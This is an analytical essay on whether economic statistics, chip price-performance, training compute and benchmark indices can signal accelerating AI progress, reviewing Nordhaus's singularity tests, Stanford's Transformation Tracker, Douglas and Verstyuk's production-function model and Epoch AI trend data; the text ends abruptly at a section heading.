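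This leaves IT that consumers buy directly, about 2.5% of GDP. In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus calculates that understating its productivity growth by 10% a year would lower measured growth by only 0.025% a year. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, a quarter of the TFP growth he reports for 2000 to 2014. A measurement error of that size would matter for the debate about slow productivity growth, but it is far too small to hide a singularity.

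### Extrapolating the capital share

Nordhaus's most specific date comes from the capital share. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. In the data, the share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. His date of 2100 implies that it stood at about 40% in 2015:

(80 − 40) / 0.47 ≈ 85 years, and 2015 + 85 = 2100.

Nordhaus allows 20 years either way, depending on which years the regression covers. The range should probably be wider, because he estimates the trend since 1990 at only 0.19 points a year. At that rate, the singularity would take about 210 years and arrive after 2200. He also notes that housing and mismeasurement may explain much of the rise, in which case even this slower trend is too fast.

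But a straight line could also give too late a date. In his model, the capital share rises each year by

α(1 − α) × (σ − 1)/σ × (the rate at which effective capital, *AK*, outgrows labour).

If the capital share is 40%, σ is 1.25 and effective capital outgrows labour by 10% a year, the capital share rises by 0.24 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.48 percentage points a year. Nordhaus measured almost exactly this trend, so an economy heading for a singularity could have shown the same slow rise at first. The rise would then speed up as capital accumulated faster.

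The capital share alone would have been poor evidence, but productivity growth distinguishes the two cases. In the same example, output per worker would already be growing by 40% of 10%, or 4% a year, and American productivity growth was well below that.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near". He counted four of the six results as negative or ambiguous and two as weakly positive, and both positive trends would take about a century to reach a singularity.

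### What a null result rules out

Capabilities could improve long before any of these series move. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) describe the usual sequence for a technology with many uses. It gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and then productivity rises across the economy. They point out that in the past productivity has risen years after the investment, so the lack of a large signal in 2026 doesn't rule out later gains.

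One cause of the delay is that speeding up a task doesn't necessarily make a firm more productive. If a programmer writes code 10% faster but testing takes as long as before, the firm may gain very little. Integrating AI into a firm's systems also takes money and time, and Soto and colleagues cite surveys in which use remains shallow even where many firms report that they have adopted AI.

Economy-wide figures also dilute changes in a small sector. In Nordhaus's example, computers had a share of about 2.0% in 2000 and were getting 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share would reach 2.6% after ten years, which would add only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

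We can roughly check Nordhaus's tests against the years since he collected his data. By mid-2026, AI systems had saturated benchmarks based on school and professional exams, and the length of software task they could complete was doubling every several months. But Soto and colleagues found that productivity trends in industries highly exposed to AI were much the same as before. Anyone who judged AI's abilities by productivity growth would have missed most of this progress.

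Narrower series may move sooner. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks employment at 25,000 American firms. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The gap is much smaller for workers of all ages, whose employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed, because the young group is only 7.4% of the workforce in the sample. Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap, and some attribute similar patterns to remote work.

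Nordhaus was testing whether cheap computing was already making the economy accelerate, and economy-wide statistics are the right evidence for that. It would be a mistake to use his result as a forecast of AI capabilities. A forum thread, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, was about whether his tests were a good check on predicted AI timelines. One participant thought that economic arguments of this kind put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but still left a meaningful chance of one soon. They also complained that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

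The tests can reject the claim that IT had accelerated American economic growth by the mid-2010s. They also count against the idea that cheaper computing automatically raises growth, since computing had been getting cheaper for over 70 years without doing so. If the elasticity stays roughly where it was, the tests make a gradual approach to a singularity within a decade or two of 2015 look unlikely.

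That condition is doubtful. Past elasticities describe how easily firms could replace people with the machines of the time. An AI that could do work earlier machines couldn't might raise the elasticity, and Nordhaus saw no reason why it should stay constant. He gives the example of aircraft, where output per pilot doubles when the crew goes from two pilots to one, but becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this shift directly, as machines taking over a growing share of tasks. They find that capital's productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's.

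The tests therefore can't rule out human-level AI in 2030 or 2040, or a late and sudden acceleration. Nordhaus expected a singularity to "flash warning signals" that would give people time to prepare. This is plausible if capital's share climbs for decades, as in his simulation, but there would be less warning if new AI systems suddenly made labour much easier to replace.

Nordhaus's tests are even less informative about risk, because a weapon can be dangerous without visibly affecting the defence payroll. He applied the same reasoning to warfare and found that the share of US defence spending that went to pay had risen slightly, whereas automation should lower it. Yet he also described robot sentries and surveillance vehicles that could already operate autonomously, and worried about an arms race in superintelligent systems.

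### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, launched the Takeoff Tracker, later renamed the Transformation Tracker, a set of indicators that updates Nordhaus's tests every month. The lab uses it to look for signs of an economic change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The lab dropped the other three for these reasons:

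- The elasticity of substitution is hard to estimate consistently and promptly.
- The ratio of capital to output could move either way. Firms might build up capital before automation raises output much, but in the long run each unit of capital should produce more, which would lower the ratio. Nordhaus's own equations have this property when capital is not adjusted for its rising productivity.
- Productivity growth that the standard accounts miss is, by definition, hard to find in regularly published data. The lab planned to add a measure based on its surveys of how much people value free digital goods.

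The lab replaced them with output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use, electricity generation and capital's share of value along whole supply chains. The supply-chain measure matters because a share of 100% would mean machines could reproduce themselves without human labour.

The lab reasoned that a real transformation must eventually show up in direct measures of economic impact, so it chose these over "more leading, speculative indicators". A benchmark score or a data-centre budget might rise without ever changing the economy. But direct measures reveal a transformation later, since the lab itself says they are where effects "ultimately" become visible. Soto and colleagues instead track capabilities, chip costs and investment alongside productivity and jobs.

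The readings of 1 July 2026 were as follows.

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
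| Contradictory | None |

Real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild since the launch. The lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation". A later overview by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which includes survey data from July, repeats this conclusion.

The two strong readings are weaker evidence than they sound. To grade a series, the lab fits a trend up to 2019 and simulates how the series would have varied if the trend had stopped in 2010. It counts a value above 95% of the simulations as strong evidence and one between 80% and 95% as mild. A series that kept rising after 2010 can therefore get a strong grade without accelerating. The lab chose this test deliberately, because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. In its notes, the lab describes both strong series as continuing their historical upward trends, so they might have received the same grade even if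 chatbots had never been invented.

If all 12 series had really stayed flat, about a fifth of them, or 2.4 on average, would still score mild or strong by chance. Six did, which is more than chance would predict, but several of the series overlap, so they amount to fewer than 12 separate tests.

Nordhaus and the lab disagree about whether a singularity would raise or lower real interest rates. Nordhaus wrote that rates would fall to zero as superintelligent capital accumulated. The lab counts rising rates as evidence of a singularity, because capital would earn more and because people who expect to be much richer demand a higher return on savings. Nordhaus's equations seem to support the lab's view, since each unit of capital in them becomes ever more productive. But interest rates respond to many things other than AI, so a small change would be hard to interpret whichever side is right.

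Brynjolfsson's view of productivity has been more optimistic than his lab's tracker readings. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the ten-year average, and attributed the rise to AI bringing benefits after years of investment. The Decoder also noted that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. The tracker still rated labour productivity as neutral in July 2026, with no break from recent levels.

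## Computing capital and AI output over the long run

While Nordhaus looked for the effects of cheap computing on the whole economy, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) looked for its effects on AI in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They combined the American stock of computers with the number of American computer scientists, and compared the result with six measures of AI output, two of which cover about five decades. They concluded that Moore's law has been the main driver of AI progress, but that AI output grows much more slowly than computing. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing doubled about every two.

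If they are right, forecasters have a stable formula for turning a general IT indicator into a forecast of AI progress.

### Measuring computers, people and AI

Computing capital, *K*, is the combined speed in FLOP per second of all privately owned computers in the United States. Douglas and Verstyuk estimate it in three steps:

1. They take each year's private investment in computers and peripheral equipment from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts.
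2. They divide it by that year's price of one FLOP per second, which comes from a table on Wikipedia. The result, *I*, is the speed of the machines bought that year.
3. They add the new machines to what remains of the old ones, where δ is the depreciation rate:

*K*(*t*) = (1 − δ)*K*(*t* − 1) + (1 − δ/2)*I*(*t*).

Spending on computers grew modestly and old machines lose value quickly, so nearly all the growth in *K* comes from the falling price of computing. In practice, *K* is close to a smoothed price-performance series.

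They measure labour, *L*, by counting the people the census lists as computer systems analysts or computer scientists. To support using a simple headcount, they point out that real wages in these jobs have exceeded average wages by a fairly constant margin since 1970.

The measures of AI output include the number of AI papers and AI patents published each year. They also include the rating of the best chess program, the best score at predicting words in a collection of texts called the Penn Treebank, and the best score at labelling the photographs in ImageNet.

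A single benchmark stops being useful once models get perfect scores, so the Aggregate State of the Art in ML (ASOTA) Index was built to accept new ones. Its data come from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results, and cover 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset, such as English-to-German translation on a particular set of sentences. Only 1,106 of the pairs have ten or more results.

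Each day, the index grows by the average improvement among the pairs with a new record, multiplied by the number of these pairs and divided by the number of pairs added in the past year. Pairs with more results count for more in the average. For example, if 10 pairs improve by an average of 5%, and researchers added 500 pairs in the past year, the index rises by 5% × 10/500, or 0.1%. The index therefore depends on both the number of records researchers report and the size of the improvements. More researchers could raise it even if the best models were improving no faster than before.

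### Why output doubles every ten years

The model is a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics:

*Y* = *A K*^α *L*^(1−α).

*Y* is output and *A* is productivity, which covers everything that affects output other than the amounts of computing and labour. The exponent α is an elasticity, so 1% more computing raises output by α%. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles output.

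Douglas and Verstyuk estimate α from payrolls instead of choosing the value that best fits the data. Managers buy more computers and hire more people when research is going well, so a fitted α would mix the effect of computing on output with the effect of output on computing. In a competitive market, employers hire until the last worker adds only as much value as they are paid. In a Cobb–Douglas model, that makes the wage (1 − α)*Y*/*L*, so the total wage bill for *L* workers is (1 − α)*Y* and workers' share of income is 1 − α.

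In 2017, American firms that sell research and development services paid about 80% of their value added to employees, so α = 0.20. For the whole economy, α would be about 0.45. The only number left to fit is the average of *A* for each output measure, which moves the predicted line up or down without changing its slope.

In growth rates, the formula becomes

g(*Y*) = g(*A*) + αg(*K*) + (1 − α)g(*L*).

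Computing that doubles every two years grows by half a doubling a year. Multiplying that by 0.20 gives a tenth of a doubling a year, so output doubles every ten years.

This calculation holds the number of researchers constant, but the number of computer scientists grew faster than overall employment, although its growth slowed after 2000. If the number of researchers grew by 3% a year, output would double in about seven and a half years. The 5:1 ratio leaves out this growth, even though the two authors consider researchers the most underappreciated input. They also report that papers and patents mostly lie above the model's predictions in the early years and below them in the last decade, which is consistent with the predicted growth being slightly too fast.

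Because the exponent is small, doubling all computing raises AI output by only 15%, whereas doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%. If computing took three years to double instead of two, there would be less than a third as much of it as expected after a decade, but AI output would be only about 21% lower. Even a forecaster who knew about such a large slowdown in advance would therefore have to change the forecast only slightly. Computing can still be the main driver of progress because it grows so much faster than the workforce.

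### How much the fit shows

R² is the share of the variation in a series that a model accounts for.

| Output measure | R² | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.93 | 25 |
| Papers | 0.88 | 26 |
| Chess rating | 0.79 | 22 |
| ASOTA Index | 0.73 | 14 |
| Penn Treebank | 0.71 | 9 |
| ImageNet | 0.66 | 12 |

The data have one observation per decade before 2000 and one per year afterwards. The figures for computer scientists start in 1970, so only three of the 26 observations for papers come from before 2000. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that a few decades of annual data, in which each year resembles the one before, is a small sample.

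Two growing series usually correlate, but these R² values deserve a little more credit than that, because the authors did not fit the slope. A savings account would do well here only if it happened to grow at the right speed. Even so, a model can be badly wrong about growth and still get a respectable R². If a series grows exponentially at rate *b* and the model predicts rate *m*, then

R² = 1 − (1 − *m*/*b*)².

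A model that predicts half the true growth rate gets 0.75, higher than the scores for ASOTA, Penn Treebank and ImageNet. The benchmark measures doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years, growing much faster than papers. After 2012, patents grew as fast as the benchmark measures.

The authors compare their model only with a doubling every two years, which it beats easily. They do not compare it with a plain time trend, use it to forecast years they held back, or test whether AI output speeds up when computing does.

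A simple time trend might fit AI patents just as well as data on computing do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits exponential curves to AI patents from 2010 to 2023, with the date as the only input, and gets an R² of 0.95. The comparison is not a fair one, since the curve has a fitted slope and covers a shorter period. Still, an R² of 0.93 for patents is no evidence that data on computing add any information beyond the date.

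In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied five areas where they could estimate how much computing power particular systems used. They first compared performance with computing power directly, then compared changes in the two from one observation to the next.

| Area | R² for levels | R² for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Go | 0.49 | 0.24 |
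| Oil exploration at BP | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Weather, four days ahead | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Protein folding | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The protein-folding result is based on only five systems. The two chess figures come from samples of different sizes, so they are not strictly comparable. In all other cases, most of the apparent explanatory power disappears.

Computing may still have had an effect. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 extra rating points in the first analysis and 209 in the second. Thompson and colleagues also cite experiments. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. A test on changes is also strict, because engineers may need years to make full use of new hardware.

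These tests used the computing power of the systems themselves. A national stock of computers is a much less direct measure, so it would probably do worse.

The price data are another problem. Thompson and colleagues compared published price indexes, including the one on Wikipedia's page about FLOPS, with the actual costs of chess and Go systems. None of the indexes gave "even an approximate fit". Douglas and Verstyuk use a later version of the Wikipedia table, and nearly all the growth in their measure of computing capital comes from it.

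### What it means for AI output to double

Unlike a doubling of papers, a doubling of chess ability depends on the scale used to measure it. In the Elo rating system, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. Douglas and Verstyuk divide ratings by 400 and treat the result as a logarithm, so their output measure is in effect those odds, which double with every 120 points.

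The elasticity also depends on this choice. Thompson and colleagues find that ten times as much computing power adds 242 points in chess, which multiplies the odds of winning by about four and implies an elasticity of 0.6. When they use the rating itself as output, they get 0.05 for the same relation. The 0.20 from payrolls lies between the two. Economic theory does not determine which scale is right, yet the choice determines whether the model predicts progress that is too fast or too slow.

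This weakens another argument for the model. Scaling laws describe how the performance of one kind of AI model improves with training compute, and their exponents are typically between 0.05 and 0.15. Douglas and Verstyuk count the similarity to 0.20 as further evidence for their approach, although they admit that scaling laws cover one model on one task, while their own formula covers the whole field. But the difference matters for forecasting, because an exponent of 0.10 would make output double every 20 years instead of every ten.

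The number of papers measures one year's output, whereas a record on ImageNet is the best result so far and cannot fall. Yet the formula would predict a lower record if computing and the workforce both shrank, unless productivity rose to compensate. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) avoids this problem by using researchers and computing to explain additions to an existing stock of technology.

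### AI's share of the computers

*K* also includes American computers that run payrolls, websites and video games. The relevant input to the model is only the computing used for AI research, which is *K* multiplied by φ, AI's share of all computing. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that φ is constant, so it can be absorbed into *A*.

They give good reasons to doubt this themselves. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. This is a rough guide to AI's share, because Nvidia sells its chips worldwide and many go to video-game players. But if AI's share rose sixfold in 12 years, it doubled every 4.6 years. AI computing would then have doubled every 1.4 years instead of every two, and AI output every seven years instead of every ten. That is considerably faster, but still far slower than the benchmarks' doubling time of 2.5 to 3 years.

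With α at 0.20, output doubles every 2.5 years only if computing doubles every six months. The study points out that the training compute of milestone models grew about this fast between 2010 and 2022, and that using this rate would improve the fit for ASOTA and most other measures, but not for papers.

However, AI computing as a whole can't have grown that fast if it began anywhere near 3% of the total. Doubling every six months for 12 years is a 17-million-fold increase, while computing that doubles every two years grows only 64-fold. AI's share would have had to rise about 260,000-fold, but a 3% share can rise only 33-fold before it reaches 100%. Individual training runs could grow so quickly because they started as a tiny fraction of all computing.

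The model counts all computer scientists, so it also assumes that AI's share of them is constant. The paper examines this assumption for computing but not for labour, where it matters more because the exponent is four times as large. If AI's share of computer scientists had doubled every three years, a 16-fold rise in 12 years, the model would match the benchmarks without any change in AI's share of computing. That growth would be large, but it is arithmetically possible.

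A forecaster using this model would therefore need AI-specific indicators of how much computing and how many researchers AI is getting. The general series show a smooth background trend, which can't account for the faster progress since about 2012.

### Later models and the end of the data

A Cobb–Douglas function also fixes the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers at one. As in Nordhaus's model, α would rise as computing got cheaper if the true elasticity were above one, and fall if it were below one.

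*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research computing and employees at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The estimate is based on how research computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The resulting elasticity is 2.58, which means that developers can easily substitute computing for people.

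They then accounted for experiments needing more compute as models get larger. In this version, the research input is the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other at all.

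Both estimates are more than two standard errors from the elasticity of one that Douglas and Verstyuk assume, one above and one below. However, there are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assume that every developer's research computing was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They too had to treat a share as constant because nobody had published it. The results are therefore better evidence that the elasticity is unknown than that it differs from one.

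Newer theoretical work moves further away from treating computing as a single stock. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution below one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing used for experiments, training models and running them, and adds data as another input. A shortage of any of these could slow progress. Official statistics on computer investment do not separate these uses. If AI systems do part of the research, a headcount of computer scientists will also miss some of the labour.

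The natural test of the 2025 model would be to extend its series and check its predictions. EconPapers, a bibliographic database, still listed the study by Douglas and Verstyuk as a working paper in March 2026. They had presented ASOTA as an index that researchers could extend indefinitely, but Papers With Code disappeared in mid-2025. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), some of the site's historical benchmark tables are not fully recoverable. Codesota's *Papers with Code · API Reference* (2026) points to a final public copy of the data, which is no longer updated.

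Niels, a member of the open-source team at the AI company Hugging Face, has been rebuilding the leaderboards with AI agents that read papers and extract the results. If he succeeds, researchers could calculate the index again, but they would have to check that any jump came from better models rather than from a more thorough way of collecting scores.

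## Chip progress, training compute and AI capabilities since 2010

Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that AI gets a constant share of America's computers. Something similar was true of individual training runs until about 2010, because the compute used to train milestone models grew roughly as fast as computing got cheaper. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which covers more than 100 such models, estimates that their training compute doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, close to the two years of Moore's law, and about every six months between 2010 and 2022.

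The early trend is less certain than the later one. It rests on 19 models, and Moravec recalled that the machines running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Training compute could still have grown in that period, since it also rises when runs last longer. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* supports steady growth. Its figures for 1959 to 2012 double about every two years, with little sign of the "AI winters" when enthusiasm collapsed. However, OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in these older cases.

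OpenAI's original analysis, published in 2018, found that the compute used for the largest well-known results grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI attributed some of this growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It also argued that, compared with the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, the compute that goes into a single model is more likely to track how powerful the best models are.

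Other researchers soon got very different doubling times from overlapping years. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis that found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, because the language model GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In their own analysis, training compute doubled every 5.7 months (interval 4.3 to 9.0) for ordinary milestone models and every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) for a separate group of very large models that starts in late 2015. They admit that they picked the large group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards.

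All of these estimates except the one for 2018 to 2020 show growth far faster than Moore's law. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out that growth at OpenAI's pace would soon become unaffordable. Growth turned out slower than the tenfold a year that OpenAI had measured, but it was still much faster than chip progress.

### How much of the growth comes from chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. It also estimates that the price-performance of AI chips improves by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

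Because growth rates multiply, the chips' share of the growth is a ratio of logarithms. For a fivefold overall rise and a 49% rise from chips, the share is ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.40/1.61, or about a quarter. Under the older rule of thumb that price-performance doubles every two years, or grows 1.41-fold a year, it is 0.35/1.61, or about a fifth. Using the extremes of both of Epoch AI's intervals gives a range of 17% to 37%.

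The rest comes from spending more on each run, by using more chips or using them for longer. This fits well with Epoch AI's estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, since 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2.

Epoch AI's quarterly data on chip sales allow a check using figures from the same period, though they cover all AI chips, not only those used for training. Buyers spent $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. The computing power sold per quarter therefore rose about 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, price-performance again accounts for a quarter of that growth.

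But the starting date matters a lot. From the first quarter of 2024, spending rose 2.7-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold, so better chips supplied almost half of the growth in computing power. Spending had surged in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was growing more slowly when Nvidia's much better Blackwell chips arrived. The chips' share therefore depends on the period chosen, and it rises whenever spending growth slows.

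The 49% figure is probably not a fluke of three unusual years. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

A longer series gives a somewhat lower figure. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, examined chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. At 16-bit precision, which suits AI, speed grew by 62.3% a year. But launch prices rose by 14.8% a year, so performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, almost exactly a doubling every two years. Forecasts based on chip speed alone will therefore overestimate how much computing power a developer can afford.

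AI hardware and hardware for general science have also diverged in numerical precision. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, as does the Linpack benchmark used to rank the TOP500 supercomputers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips peaked in 2022 and then fell, as the company prioritized shorter number formats. A new chip can now be faster for AI but slower on Linpack, so TOP500 results and AI hardware indicators can diverge even when the chips come from the same factory.

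Better algorithms further reduce the chips' share of AI progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the study that Cotra relied on for image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the best method in 2019 matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had needed in 2012. They credit Moore's law with an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. For 2012 to 2018, they multiplied a 25-fold gain in efficiency by OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold rise in training compute, and concluded that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold.

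*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) makes a similar calculation with later data. Training compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years. Moore's law accounts for a factor of two, so spending rises eightfold, or nearly triples each year. With algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year.

The table shows both calculations as shares of the growth in effective compute. The last row uses Epoch AI's figures of fivefold and 49%, and the roughly threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from the retrospective on Cotra's forecasts.

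| Estimate | Chips | Spending and longer runs | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012 to 2018 | 13% | 67% | 20% |
| Korinek, 2024 | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Epoch AI's latest rates | 15% | 45% | 41% |

Korinek also used Epoch AI's data on training compute, so the agreement on chips is weaker evidence than it appears. The percentage split between chips and algorithms is also uncertain. Hernandez and Brown weren't sure which had contributed more. Their method measures how much less compute an existing ability needs over time, so it misses any algorithm that made the ability possible. They guess that scaling up an older game-playing program to AlphaGo's level could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more.

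### Whether algorithms and hardware can be separated

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, the source of Brundage's estimate, Grace (2013) mostly estimated algorithmic progress by taking the total progress in a field and subtracting roughly what faster hardware would have produced. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for about half. The results were similar for Go and a variety of physics simulations. In factoring, the record had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while computing power rose ten-thousandfold, and she could not tell how much of the gain came from hardware.

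Grace warned that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly, so readers should treat many of her estimates as optimistic. A later MIT survey, *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, found that gains from algorithms vastly outpaced gains from hardware in 14% of problems. Someone who picked examples only from that 14% would think that hardware hardly mattered.

For language models, the gain from better algorithms depends on how much compute the developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, compared with a 32-fold gain from Moore's law. By those figures, hardware supplied 26% of the combined gain on a log scale. But for a small training run of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms might have improved only about 20-fold, in which case hardware supplied 54%.

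The difference comes mostly from replacing LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. This switch began around 2017 and accounts for 72% of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute. A transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a developer who could only afford small runs would have gained much less from the switch.

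This quantifies the problem Brundage described of dividing credit between compute and algorithms. Some of the gains that the decomposition attributes to algorithms came from greater scale. That should raise the importance of compute relative to algorithms, but it raises the importance of chip prices much less, because most of the extra scale came from bigger budgets.

### Who can afford a given capability

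Chip prices matter more for a different question: how soon other developers can reproduce something that the leaders have already done. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the link with a simple formula,

*p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*)).

A developer invests *i* dollars. Hardware price-performance *f*_h determines how many operations the money buys, and algorithmic efficiency *f*_a determines the performance *p* those operations achieve. When either improves, the developer can train a better model on the same budget or reach the same performance for less money. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

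Chips account for a larger share of progress when performance is held fixed, because spending growth no longer contributes. If price-performance grows by 49% a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about 4.5-fold a year, and chips' share of the progress rises from 15% to 27%. A model that costs $100 million to train would then cost $1 million after about three years, or after about four if chips stopped improving.

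The price of computing therefore has some bearing on risk. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to reach more people as costs fall. A forecaster worried about a small group training its own dangerous model has good reason to watch chip prices. Chip prices would be less useful for a model whose developer publishes its parameters, since anyone can download it without paying to train it.

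Better chips account for even less of the fall in the price of running models. Epoch AI reports that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. On a log scale, a 49% annual gain from hardware accounts for 18% of the slowest decline and 6% of the fastest. Lower prices haven't led to smaller bills, and *The Price of Progress* attributes much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks to the use of more costly models.

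### Indicators from 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 several of these series have changed pace, which makes it possible to ask whether they changed together.

| Indicator | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| Combined speed of the TOP500 | Up 25% in the half-year to June 2026 | Up 4.4% in the half-year to November 2026 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 2024 purchases 23% better than 2023's | 2025 purchases 91% better than 2024's |
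| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | About 6-fold a year in 2023 | About 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold a year since 2020 | The same trend |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 6 points a year for non-reasoning models | 14 points a year since September 2024 |

The ECI uses a method that psychologists developed for school tests, where students may have sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from all the results at once, so a model can get a score without taking every test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the approach, calculates the scores without using dates or compute, so a match between the index and the compute trend can't simply result from how the index is calculated.

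Chip price-performance rose sharply after mid-2024, and growth in the ECI sped up in September 2024. At first sight, the two departed from their trends together, which would be real evidence of a link between chip progress and AI capabilities.

But the ECI's faster trend begins with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models came out before the last quarter of 2024, when Blackwell chips first appear in Epoch AI's sales table. Cheaper computing may have helped sustain the faster pace in 2025 and 2026, but it can't have started it.

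Even perfect figures for chip progress and training compute would not have warned a forecaster in early 2024 that AI capabilities would start improving faster. Training compute was already growing fivefold a year when the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was rising by 6 points a year, and Epoch AI reports no change in that growth rate when the ECI began rising by 14 points a year. Korinek notes that reasoning models use substantial compute while answering, which measures of training compute leave out.

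The measures of AI's output agree more closely. Models' time horizons on software tasks were also growing fast. Both kinds of measure record results, so they can confirm that progress has sped up, but not why.

Benchmarks can also overstate what models can do. Epoch AI's *Publications* page summarises a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two models at the top of the ECI, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The index is a better guide to AI capability than any chip series, but its rise of 14 points a year measures progress on benchmarks and does not correspond to a fixed increase in useful work.

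FLOP is becoming a less reliable measure of computing capacity. Running an AI agent, a model that carries out a long series of steps by itself, also depends on how fast chips can fetch data from memory and exchange it with each other. Epoch AI built an index that includes both and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for capacity measured in FLOP alone.

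Korinek recommends four groups of indicators for early signs of human-level AI: research breakthroughs, the benchmark results of new products, the use of AI at work, and financial markets. He begins his account of AI progress with Moore's law and treats cheap computing as part of the explanation, but he does not include chip prices among his indicators.

### When AI makes other computing scarcer

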